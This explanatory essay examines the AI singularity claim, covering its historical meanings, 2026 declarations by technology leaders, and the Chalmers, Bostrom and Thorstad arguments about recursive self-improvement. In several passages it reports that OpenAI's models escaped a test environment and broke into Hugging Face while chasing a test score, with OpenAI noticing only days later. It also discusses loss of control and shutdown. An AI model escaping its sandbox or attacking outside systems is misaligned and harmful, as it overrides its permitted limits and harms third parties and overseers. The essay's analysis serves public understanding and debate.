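# The AI singularity claim: its arguments, its testability and its critics

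## What people mean by the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence (AI) changes the world so quickly and deeply that history breaks with what came before. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains. The singularity claim is that advanced AI will cause such a break in history. For decades, the people who made this claim placed the singularity in the future, often the distant future. In 2026, several heads of technology companies said it was already happening.

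On 25 July 2026 the podcaster Ti Morse released *Sam Altman* (2026), an interview with the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. "We're now, like, in the singularity," Altman said. In ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), which quotes him more fully, he calls it the moment he and his colleagues used to discuss "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way". Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its rival, spoke first, though press accounts often describe him as agreeing with Altman. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reproduces Musk's post on X, "We are in the Singularity", with the date 22 July. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026), Musk was answering someone else's post about recent AI advances. That post mentioned a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.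 OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and carried out the attack. Kahn's *Welcome to the singularity* (2026) notes that Musk had already declared in January that "we have entered the singularity".

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had used the word two months earlier and more carefully. He ended the main presentation at Google's developer conference on 19 May with the line "We're at the foothills of the singularity". In an interview a few hours later, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026), he said he took the term to mean "the era that we're in". The two remarks do not quite fit together, because the first places the singularity ahead of us and the second places us in it. In a conversation hosted by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he returned to the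 first description and said he expected people to realise in ten years that they had been standing in the foothills.

Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors on 19 August that the singularity had begun on 1 January. They used the word for a major inflection point in long-term trends, according to *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026). On 17 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok that this year had brought convincing evidence that the singularity was beginning. In the speech, printed in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he defines the singularity as AI drastically raising the pace of science and technology, so that humans find it hard to keep up.

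In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in the summer that none of the executives had defined the term and that, as far as he knew, nobody else had asked them to. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to some of the replies. According to TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), nobody was arguing from a shared definition because there isn't one. The word had picked up several meanings over the years, and the early statements show where they came from.

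### The early statements

Stanislaw Ulam put the idea into print in 1958, in a tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept accelerating and seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. This secondhand account is one sentence long and does not mention thinking machines. The idea was not entirely new. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams had generalized the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration", as Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025).

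In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

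Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, argued in 1983 that a technological singularity was coming. In a paper for NASA ten years later, he described how Good's mechanism would bring it about. Greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale", until the world reached "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Clark read both phrases to his audience in Bangkok. Vinge added that the event that set this off would probably surprise people, perhaps even the researchers involved. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* includes this passage. Vinge also found superhuman intelligence a problem as a novelist, because an author cannot write convincing characters who are cleverer than any human being.

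The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. He bases his argument on what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, which holds that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but a new one then takes over and climbs more steeply. Fisher and Severini describe the result as a cascade of curves that adds up to constant exponential growth. Kurzweil traces the pattern back to the Big Bang and extends it forward to the 2040s. Where Good expected humans to fall behind the machines, Kurzweil expects them to multiply their intelligence "a billion fold by merging with the intelligence we have created".

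### Four senses of the word

Between them these authors left four distinct ideas under one name:

1. An intelligence explosion. AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, which then do that work better. The usual name for this loop is recursive self-improvement, and the explosion is the rapid rise in AI capability that it drives.

2. Steadily accelerating change. Technology feeds on earlier technology, so the pace of change keeps rising along a smooth curve. Self-improving machines may be part of the curve, but the idea does not depend on them.

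3. A prediction horizon. Past some point people can no longer foresee what happens, because minds greater than theirs are shaping events.

4. A merger of humans with machines, through brain-computer interfaces, nanotechnology or some other means.

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools: intelligence explosion, accelerating change and event horizon. He thought that modest versions of the three were compatible but that bold versions contradicted one another. If technology follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions, as Kurzweil believes, then the future is predictable, which the event horizon school denies. And if a machine redesigned itself in a sudden burst, as the intelligence explosion school expects, progress would depart from those smooth curves.

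Yudkowsky's schools do not include merger, but Fisher and Severini count it among the most consequential theories, along with the explosion and the horizon. They cite a survey by the futures researcher Anders Sandberg that lists nine overlapping models. Sandberg separates the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work, from the explosion that might produce it. In one of his models, contrary to the usual picture, the singularity is the point at which change stops speeding up and begins to slow down.

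The singularity could happen in one of these senses without happening in the others. If human engineers, with no help from AI, kept doubling the power of computers every two years for another century, change would accelerate without an intelligence explosion. If an AI system redesigned itself over one summer and overtook every human researcher, while people kept the brains they were born with, there would be an explosion without a merger. A horizon might require neither an explosion nor a merger. The technology writer Kevin Kelly admits, in a reply to a reader, that he had conflated a transition as drastic as crossing into a black hole with an intelligence explosion as the means of reaching it. He now thinks such a transition could come any day, well before what most people call the singularity.

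Shivam reports that in March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the industry had effectively reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI at human level in every area. A few months later, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". The two views are compatible, because a machine that matches people need not go on improving itself.

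### Three shapes of growth

Some of the confusion is about exponential growth, which means growth at a constant percentage rate. Its doubling time stays fixed. The quantity becomes enormous, but the curve never turns vertical, and no date on it is special. From any point on the curve, whether 1986 or 2026, the past looks flat and the future looks steep.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes eight months, the next four, then two, then one, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen months, and the formula reaches infinity on a specific date. That date is a mathematical singularity, where the formula must fail because nothing real becomes infinite. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen fits a curve of this kind to measures related to AI, gets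 a Tuesday in 2034, and cautiously concludes that by then either the system will have turned into something qualitatively new or growth will have levelled off and the hyperbola will have been wrong.

S-shaped growth looks exponential at first and then flattens as it nears a limit. Kurzweil's cascade is a series of such curves, and his law holds only if a new technology arrives whenever an old one levels off.

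Kurzweil's Singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense, because his law is exponential and exponential growth never becomes infinite at a finite date. He has to choose a date by deciding how much machine intelligence would be momentous. In Good's loop, if each round of improvement shortens the next by enough, growth is hyperbolic and the formula gives a date at which it becomes infinite.

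On an S-shaped curve, growth is fastest at the inflection point and slows afterward, which sets this meaning apart from Sandberg's other definitions. Read this way, the Collisons' phrase implies that growth will slow, presumably the opposite of what they wanted to tell their investors.

### The 2026 declarations, sense by sense

ABC News took Altman to mean that AI had crossed the threshold of improving itself, but he claimed less in his own writing. In June 2025 he wrote on his blog that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", a line that Fortune (2025) discussed at the time. In the same essay, as Shivam points out, he described only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI system that updates its own code with complete autonomy. Asked whether we have reached the singularity, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied,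 "No, and nor does Altman". Altman had recently said that AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which suggests he does not think AI is already fully capable of improving itself.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), grants that there are "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but he thinks AI systems still lack continual learning, the ability to retain what they learn on the job. According to The Week, he compares today's systems to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

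Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, go further and reject the idea that machines are catching up with us. AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter, according to the summary of their article in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They write that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", because AI systems vastly exceed people at some tasks and are hopeless at others that any child can do. In their view, we imagine a mind at work because the machines talk like us. The unevenness of AI's abilities is a sound objection to Good's definition, which requires a machine that is ahead of everyone at everything. It is a weaker objection to the intelligence explosion itself, because a system that could not tie a shoelace might still start one if it was good enough at designing AI systems.

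Two South African experts agreed that recursive self-improvement was the test for the singularity but disagreed about whether it had been met. Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at an investment firm, told TechCentral that the singularity had started because Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would design and write its own next version with human oversight "only at the edges". Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, rejected that conclusion. A shared definition would therefore not have ended the argument, but it would have turned it into a dispute about what happens inside AI laboratories, which people can investigate.

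Other critics added a requirement found in none of the four senses, that the AI have aims of its own. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a real singularity AI would be setting its own goals and sustaining itself. Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto said that AI systems "do not want anything". Both remarks may be right about the Hugging Face break-in, where the models were pursuing a score in a test that people had set. But Good's machine could be perfectly obedient, and he hoped it would be. An intelligence explosion does not require independent aims, although they would make it more dangerous.

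Loss of control is a separate issue, which Marcus addresses because some definitions of the singularity include it. "We can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to", he writes. That may be true, but someone has to notice the problem first. The intrusion ran over a weekend in mid-July, and according to TechCentral's chronology, OpenAI identified its own agent only some days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

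Altman's sentence is easier to defend as a statement about accelerating change, but it is also less informative. He has placed the present on "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point, but on an exponential, any year could equally be called "the moment". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objected that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity", and he is right about this version of the claim, because any exponential produces rapid progress in every decade.

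Stripe and Clark make a bolder claim because they name a start, which requires the rate itself to have changed in 2026. Kahn reports that from January, the number of companies incorporating through Stripe's Atlas service more than doubled, and new sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% on the year before, its biggest jump ever. These increases are clear, but they come from one company, and Census figures in the same article suggest a narrower cause than a historical turning point: one-person firms have risen by 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger ones has stayed roughly flat.

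Altman's optimism fits poorly with the idea that he is announcing a prediction horizon. He expects the result to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world", a forecast he couldn't justify if he thought forecasts now fail. Marcus doubts that we have lost the ability to see ahead. Bostrom answers that we might not notice if we had, just as someone falling into a black hole crosses its event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns, while "everything still seems the same as before".

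If crossing the horizon feels like nothing, as the comparison suggests, then the fact that life looks normal does not refute Altman's claim that we have crossed it. His feeling that we have crossed it is not evidence for the claim either. The comparison also slightly changes what "singularity" means, because Bostrom's horizon is a point of no return, whereas Vinge's is a limit on foresight. A society could pass a point of no return with a fairly clear view of what lay ahead.

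Marcus checks whether people have merged with AI through brain-computer interfaces, as Kurzweil describes, and finds that we are clearly not there, though nobody claimed in July that we were. According to Kahn, Musk and Altman have both said that people will eventually need to merge with computers. Kurzweil now describes merging more loosely. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he calls putting language into a machine "a way of us expanding who we are", a description broad enough to include the printing press. In the same collection, the philosopher Susan Schneider objects to the stricter idea of merging through changes to the brain. She warns that after too many changes, "the person who remains may not even be you", so people who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it.

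### A jump in capability and a rupture in society

In any of the four senses, a jump in AI capability can be confused with a rupture, which is a change in society too large and too fast to be a continuation of earlier trends. On the continuity view, AI may matter greatly but will change society at a pace comparable to that of earlier major technologies. Someone who holds this view can accept a very large jump in capability and still expect its effects to take decades to spread, because of laws, habits and the time it takes to build things.

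A jump can affect one profession far more than others, as happened in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI put online 722 papers, produced by an unreleased model, that addressed more than 370 open problems. Kahn found mathematicians profoundly shaken. Some asked whether there was any point in going on, and others expected to need months or years just to understand the proofs. For mathematicians, the jump came with something close to a rupture, but few people outside the profession had to change anything they did that week.

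Marcus makes arguments about both society and capability. His evidence about society is that employers who boast of replacing staff with AI then quietly rehire. His evidence about capability is a list of ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. He counted no more than two that current systems can do, but he made that count before the October papers. Neither observation settles the other question. Companies might rehire because they are slow to reorganise around a very capable system, and a system that fails eight of his ten tests might still upend an industry.

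Hassabis's boldest forecast is about AI's effects on society. At Stanford he said that AGI could have "10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution", ten times faster. Clark begins with capability, describing AI systems that work at the frontier of science, and ends with the growth of the world economy. Getting from one to the other takes several further steps, and Good's 1965 paragraph includes none of them because it discusses only the machines.

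## The argument from self-improving machines to a break in history

Good's paragraph of 1965 moves from a machine that designs machines to an intelligence explosion in a single step. Later writers filled in the stages between. Carried all the way to a break in history, the argument has five premises:

1. AI systems will match human experts at AI research.
2. Those systems will build better AI systems, which will build better ones still.
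3. Each gain in ability will bring a further gain of comparable size.
4. No obstacle will stop the process early.
5. The resulting superintelligence will quickly transform society.

Premises 1 to 4 yield an intelligence explosion. Premise 5 turns the explosion into a rupture.

Most of the philosophical dispute is about premise 3, because self-improvement alone does not guarantee large gains. If each generation of AI is 10% more capable than the one that built it, ability grows about a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, machines still build better machines forever, but ability never rises more than about 21% above the starting point.

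### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out formally so that opponents would have to say which part they deny. In *The Singularity* (2010), he calls a system "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

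- Equivalence premise: There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters).
- Extension premise: If there is AI, there will be AI+ (soon after, absent defeaters).
- Amplification premise: If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (soon after, absent defeaters).
- Conclusion: There will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters).

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. These deadlines are loose enough that superintelligence arriving sixty years after the first human-level AI would meet them. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

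He gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster.

Whether the extension premise holds depends on how people build the first human-level system. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at reproducing doesn't lead to more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar flaw, because past a certain point improving an emulation only makes it a more faithful copy. Chalmers thinks programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are different, because people can usually improve the program, the learning algorithm or the selection process. Today's leading systems come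 from machine learning, which fits his premise well.

The amplification premise contains Good's idea, and Chalmers derives it by mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than its maker, AI₀, and let δ be the ratio of their intelligence. If every system in the line can build a successor more intelligent than itself by at least a factor of δ, then AI₁ builds AI₂, AI₂ builds AI₃, and after enough steps the line reaches AI++. Nearly all of this follows from definitions and logic. The exception is what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, a stricter form of premise 3. It says that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems".

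Chalmers points out that the thesis doesn't have to hold "always" for the argument to work. It need hold only for one class of systems, one value of δ and enough steps, say 100, to reach superintelligence. He says much less about why it should hold even that far. He expects a 10% rise in the relevant abilities to lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than 10%. His example is Alan Turing, whose design ability differed only slightly from an average person's. Turing designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Chalmers adds that even if returns diminish, a modest rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion.

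In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his paper and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, later did so in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He objects that the Turing example covers only a single moment, at the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also argues that the example conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, and the machines he designed could not design anything.

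Both complaints are sound. Harris, in *Summary*, a short guide to Thorstad's paper, goes a little too far in saying that the thesis would have to be true at any time, since Chalmers allows it to fail eventually. But the thesis still has to hold for dozens of steps, and one anecdote about a single step is not enough to support that.

### What counts as a defeater

Every line of the argument includes the phrase "absent defeaters". Chalmers's published paper defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Situational defeaters include wars, accidents and shortages. Motivational defeaters, which Chalmers thinks are the most likely kind, include a loss of interest and deliberate prevention, whether by governments or by the machines themselves. After hearing Chalmers speak, the philosopher Massimo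 Pigliucci objected in a piece for the IEET, a technology think tank, that the phrase amounts to "absent anything that may get in the way". The conclusion would be close to trivial if the phrase meant that, but the paper's definition is narrower.

Chalmers classes diminishing returns and an upper limit on intelligence as structural obstacles, not as defeaters under this definition. Either would make a premise false, so the argument's exception for defeaters would not save it.

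Resource shortages are harder to classify, as he admits in a footnote. A shortage might prevent a system from using its capacity, or it might mean that the system never had the capacity. The distinction matters more in 2026 than in 2010 because AI research now uses so much computing power. If a lack of chips counts as a defeater, the argument's conclusion could be true even if an intelligence explosion never happened.

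### Whether intelligence is the right quantity

Some critics object to an earlier step in the argument, the idea that there is a single thing called intelligence that could grow. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this among the objections that the computer scientist Toby Walsh raised in 2016. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar point in the autumn of 2026, arguing that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his own argument doesn't need a more philosophical sense.

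Alexander's reply addresses the first half of Pinker's objection but not the half about experiments, which is a claim about bottlenecks. Chalmers has a better answer to the first half. He replaces intelligence with any capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and then asks which other abilities rise with it. An explosion still follows, but which abilities it would include is an open question. Programming ability might rise rapidly while the ability to solve scientific problems or make peace lagged far behind. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle, and it could prevent an explosion inside a laboratory from leading to the transformation of society in premise 5.

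Walsh also observed that a dog that thought faster would still never beat a decent human at chess. Chalmers could agree, because he does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. Walsh complained that singularity proponents often treat the human level as a critical threshold. Chalmers doesn't think it has to be one, because a much less intelligent system could start the process if it could improve itself. He concentrates on human-level systems because humans are the clearest case of a system able to build something cleverer than itself.

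### Bostrom's version

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* replaces Chalmers's sequence of machines with a rate:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. This version does not require strict proportionality, because recalcitrance may rise as long as optimisation power rises faster.

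Bostrom expects optimisation power to jump at what he calls the crossover, the point after which most of the effort comes from the AI itself. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online summary of the chapter, he thinks this jump alone could produce a fast or medium takeoff, and recalcitrance is likely to fall as well, in his view. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, and a medium one takes months or years. He considers a slower one less likely but doesn't exclude it.

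The shape of the growth depends on recalcitrance. If optimisation power is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential and may be quite slow. If recalcitrance instead falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, growth is hyperbolic. In Bostrom's worked example, which starts at the crossover and holds outside effort constant, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

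Bostrom offers five reasons to expect low recalcitrance, and Thorstad finds them all weak. Three describe ordinary improvements: engineers could streamline the first brain emulation, train a system on a much larger library, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad grants that these are plausible but sees no reason to think any of them would carry a system to superintelligence. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, which has taken us only so far. The other two reasons are that a single clever insight might be enough, or that a system might reach a level of general reasoning at which it could rapidly improve itself. Thorstad says these only restate the hope they are supposed to justify. A reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* added that unread text or idle hardware offered a one-time gain, which had probably already been used up. That reader thought Bostrom's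 case depended almost entirely on a huge increase in optimisation power.

Bostrom also argues from history that if computing capacity doubled every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, each additional unit must have become easier to gain, so recalcitrance must have been falling. Thorstad replies that effort was not constant and that recalcitrance was rising. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

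That conclusion does not follow for hardware, because Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit of improvement. If capacity doubles every two years from 1971 to 2014, it increases by a factor of about three million. A doubling in 2014 took eighteen times as much effort as one in 1971, but it added about three million times as many units, so the effort per unit fell more than a hundred-thousandfold. Thorstad's argument therefore depends on his other correction, that intelligence did not grow in proportion to hardware capacity. That correction is much harder to answer, because hardly anyone believes that computers became three million times more intelligent over those years.

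### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad considers a demanding version of the hypothesis, in which the intelligence of AI systems grows at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence. He writes that it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, but his objections only put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion, without showing that one is impossible.

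He argues that the burden of proof is heavy because growth this fast for this long would be extraordinary, and extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion. The objection applies to the whole chain of premises, but most strongly to premises 3 and 4, which require growth to continue. It concerns how confident anyone should be in an explosion and doesn't directly show whether one is possible or how fast it would go.

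Proponents can respond by defending a weaker claim. Thorstad points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an explosion. But twenty years still fits Chalmers's "within decades". Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, defend both a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to support. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concedes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but holds that self-improvement could still change AI systems' abilities enough, in a short time, to matter for safety. These are good replies, but they give up the dramatic growth that made the idea famous.

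#### Good ideas become harder to find

Against premise 3, Thorstad argues that research gets harder as it progresses. He compares it to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad says replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

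The best reply accepts all of this but adds that in a self-improvement loop, each discovery uses up an easy idea and also enlarges the workforce looking for the next one. Moore's law shows how much the second effect can outweigh the first. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips they were improving, the workforce would have grown about three-millionfold while the work became eighteen times harder. Real chipmaking also needs factories, though, and the numbers may be less favourable for AI software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) turns the comparison into a threshold, where growth keeps accelerating only if improvements in AI speed up research more than the rising difficulty slows it down. The objection therefore rules out an explosion if the returns fall below this threshold, but affects only its speed if they stay above it.

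Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume that the effective number of AI researchers grows in proportion to computing power. A reader of their announcement objected that each new human researcher brings different training and ideas, whereas each AI is an identical clone. Kirk-Giannini replied with a thought experiment about copying one talented engineer, Ava. All the copies would be as good as the original, while a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker candidates. The reader accepted that a few copies would help, but thought that a company staffed only by Avas would be a "literal groupthink factory". Kirk-Giannini is right about average quality, but his example does less to address the worry that every Ava would have the same blind spots.

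#### Bottlenecks

One objection to premise 4, that no obstacle stops the process early, is that a process can stall because one part of it cannot be sped up. Thorstad borrows an illustration from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a program's work can be sped up without limit but the last tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole program can become at most ten times faster, so a ten-hour job will always take at least an hour. AI development includes mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

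A loop that improved only software and ran on existing chips would not have to wait for factories. Its likely bottleneck is the computing power needed for experiments, and Pinker's point about experiment applies here too. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that whether this bottleneck stops the loop depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. If a million additional AI researchers are of little use without more computing power, the loop stalls. If they can get more out of each experiment, it may continue. The limit set by tasks that AI cannot do may also loosen. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the share of research tasks that only humans can do falls as AI improves.

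A permanent bottleneck would make an unlimited explosion impossible, while one that kept shrinking would only delay it. In Thorstad's illustration, AI research could still become ten times faster despite a permanent bottleneck, and that speedup would alarm most people who worry about AI.

#### Physical limits

Thorstad's other objection to premise 4 is that finite resources and the laws of physics limit growth. Chips overheat if too much energy passes through them, a new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars, and the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which studies how self-improvement could produce a mathematical singularity, also describes an ultimate physical limit and a limit on how fast manufacturers can release new generations of chips.

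Physical limits rule out infinite intelligence, which Chalmers had already ruled out. They would rule out superintelligence only if they capped intelligence near the human level, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the maximum. The objection is stronger as a claim about speed, because even if engineers find a way around each physical constraint, growth can slow while they look.

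#### Big inputs, small gains

Computers have improved exponentially for decades, but Thorstad denies that their intelligence has. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who says that intelligence grew in proportion has to explain what "33 million times more intelligent" means. This is a further objection to premise 3. It also bears on speed, because if intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs, exponential growth in intelligence needs inputs that grow faster than exponentially.

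Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on how it is measured. In the Elo system used to rate chess players, each additional 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers recognized the general problem, writing that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. His critics can likewise choose a measure that favors their conclusion.

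Thorstad invited proponents to produce a measure that showed consistent exponential growth, and wrote that they had not yet offered a plausible one. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes in half of its attempts. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reports that on certain software tasks the time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. This meets Thorstad's challenge for one kind of work. It doesn't show that AI caused the growth, because computing power was also growing exponentially.

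### Which facts have changed

Other evidence besides the time horizon has appeared since Thorstad's paper. As recently as December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* argued that no AI design had ever shown "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement", and that progress was not accelerating in a way that suggested it. The first claim may still hold if "autonomous" is taken strictly, because people still direct the work. The second is now harder to defend because of an assessment, cited by Williams, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that most of the current acceleration was probably due to AI itself.

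Turing's machines could not design anything, but today's AI systems do part of the work of building their successors. Premises 1 and 2 are therefore far less speculative than they were when Chalmers defended them, or when Thorstad granted some of them for the sake of argument. The weakness in the Turing example remains, however, because a recent acceleration is also a local observation. It shows that the gains were large at one stage, but not how long they will stay large.

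Thorstad's historical figures on drugs, crops and chips still hold, as does the arithmetic of bottlenecks. His appeal to low prior probability is now somewhat weaker. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached one in July 2025. Williams takes this as a sign that enthusiasts have predicted capabilities better than many of their critics. Predicting what an AI system will be able to do is a different task from predicting how fast a feedback loop will run, but anyone who relied on general scepticism to predict capabilities should be less confident in using it to predict the loop's speed.

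### Direction, speed and scale

Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, calls the current view the superintelligence perspective and divides it into three claims. The first, imminent self-improvement, is that AI will probably automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, greatly speeding up progress. The second, imminent superintelligence, is that this process will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third, imminent transformation, is that those systems will radically change the world very soon after they arrive, whereas electricity and the internet took decades.

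The first of these corresponds roughly to premises 1 and 2, the second to 3 and 4, and the third to premise 5. Williams's version adds a deadline. Chalmers's argument allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive, but anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years needs it to arrive much sooner.

Williams splits each claim into two parts, one about where AI is going and one about how fast and how far it will go. He is broadly sympathetic to scepticism about the claims taken together, but he thinks the good sceptical arguments show at most that supporters are wrong about speed and scale, and that the strongest do not dispute the direction. Self-improvement may be slower than supporters expect, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual.

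Thorstad's paper mostly supports Williams. Thorstad accepts that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the assumptions about growth. The main exception is the case where diminishing returns are steep enough to stop the self-improvement loop, and even then AI could keep improving through ordinary human research. Other sceptics do deny the direction. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), states flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI are unable to create superintelligent AI. Newport is a counterexample only if he has a good argument for that denial, because Williams's point is about which sceptical arguments are good. Williams is wary of confident statements about what AI will never do, and such statements have often proved wrong in recent years.

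But a rupture is defined by its speed and scale, so the singularity claim can be false even if the enthusiasts are right about the direction of change. If AI slowly took over its own development, passed human ability sometime in the 2080s and spread through the economy over the following fifty years, the continuity view of history would be correct. A sceptic who disputes only speed and scale is therefore disputing the central part of the claim.

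The speed of the rise also affects what people should do. Bostrom's argument that superintelligence could destroy humanity relies on one project pulling far ahead before others can react. Thorstad notes that a slower rise would give rivals time to compete and society time to respond, and would leave more of the work to later generations, who will know more. Williams, however, knows of no decisive argument against the faster scenario, so he thinks the chance that it is right should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

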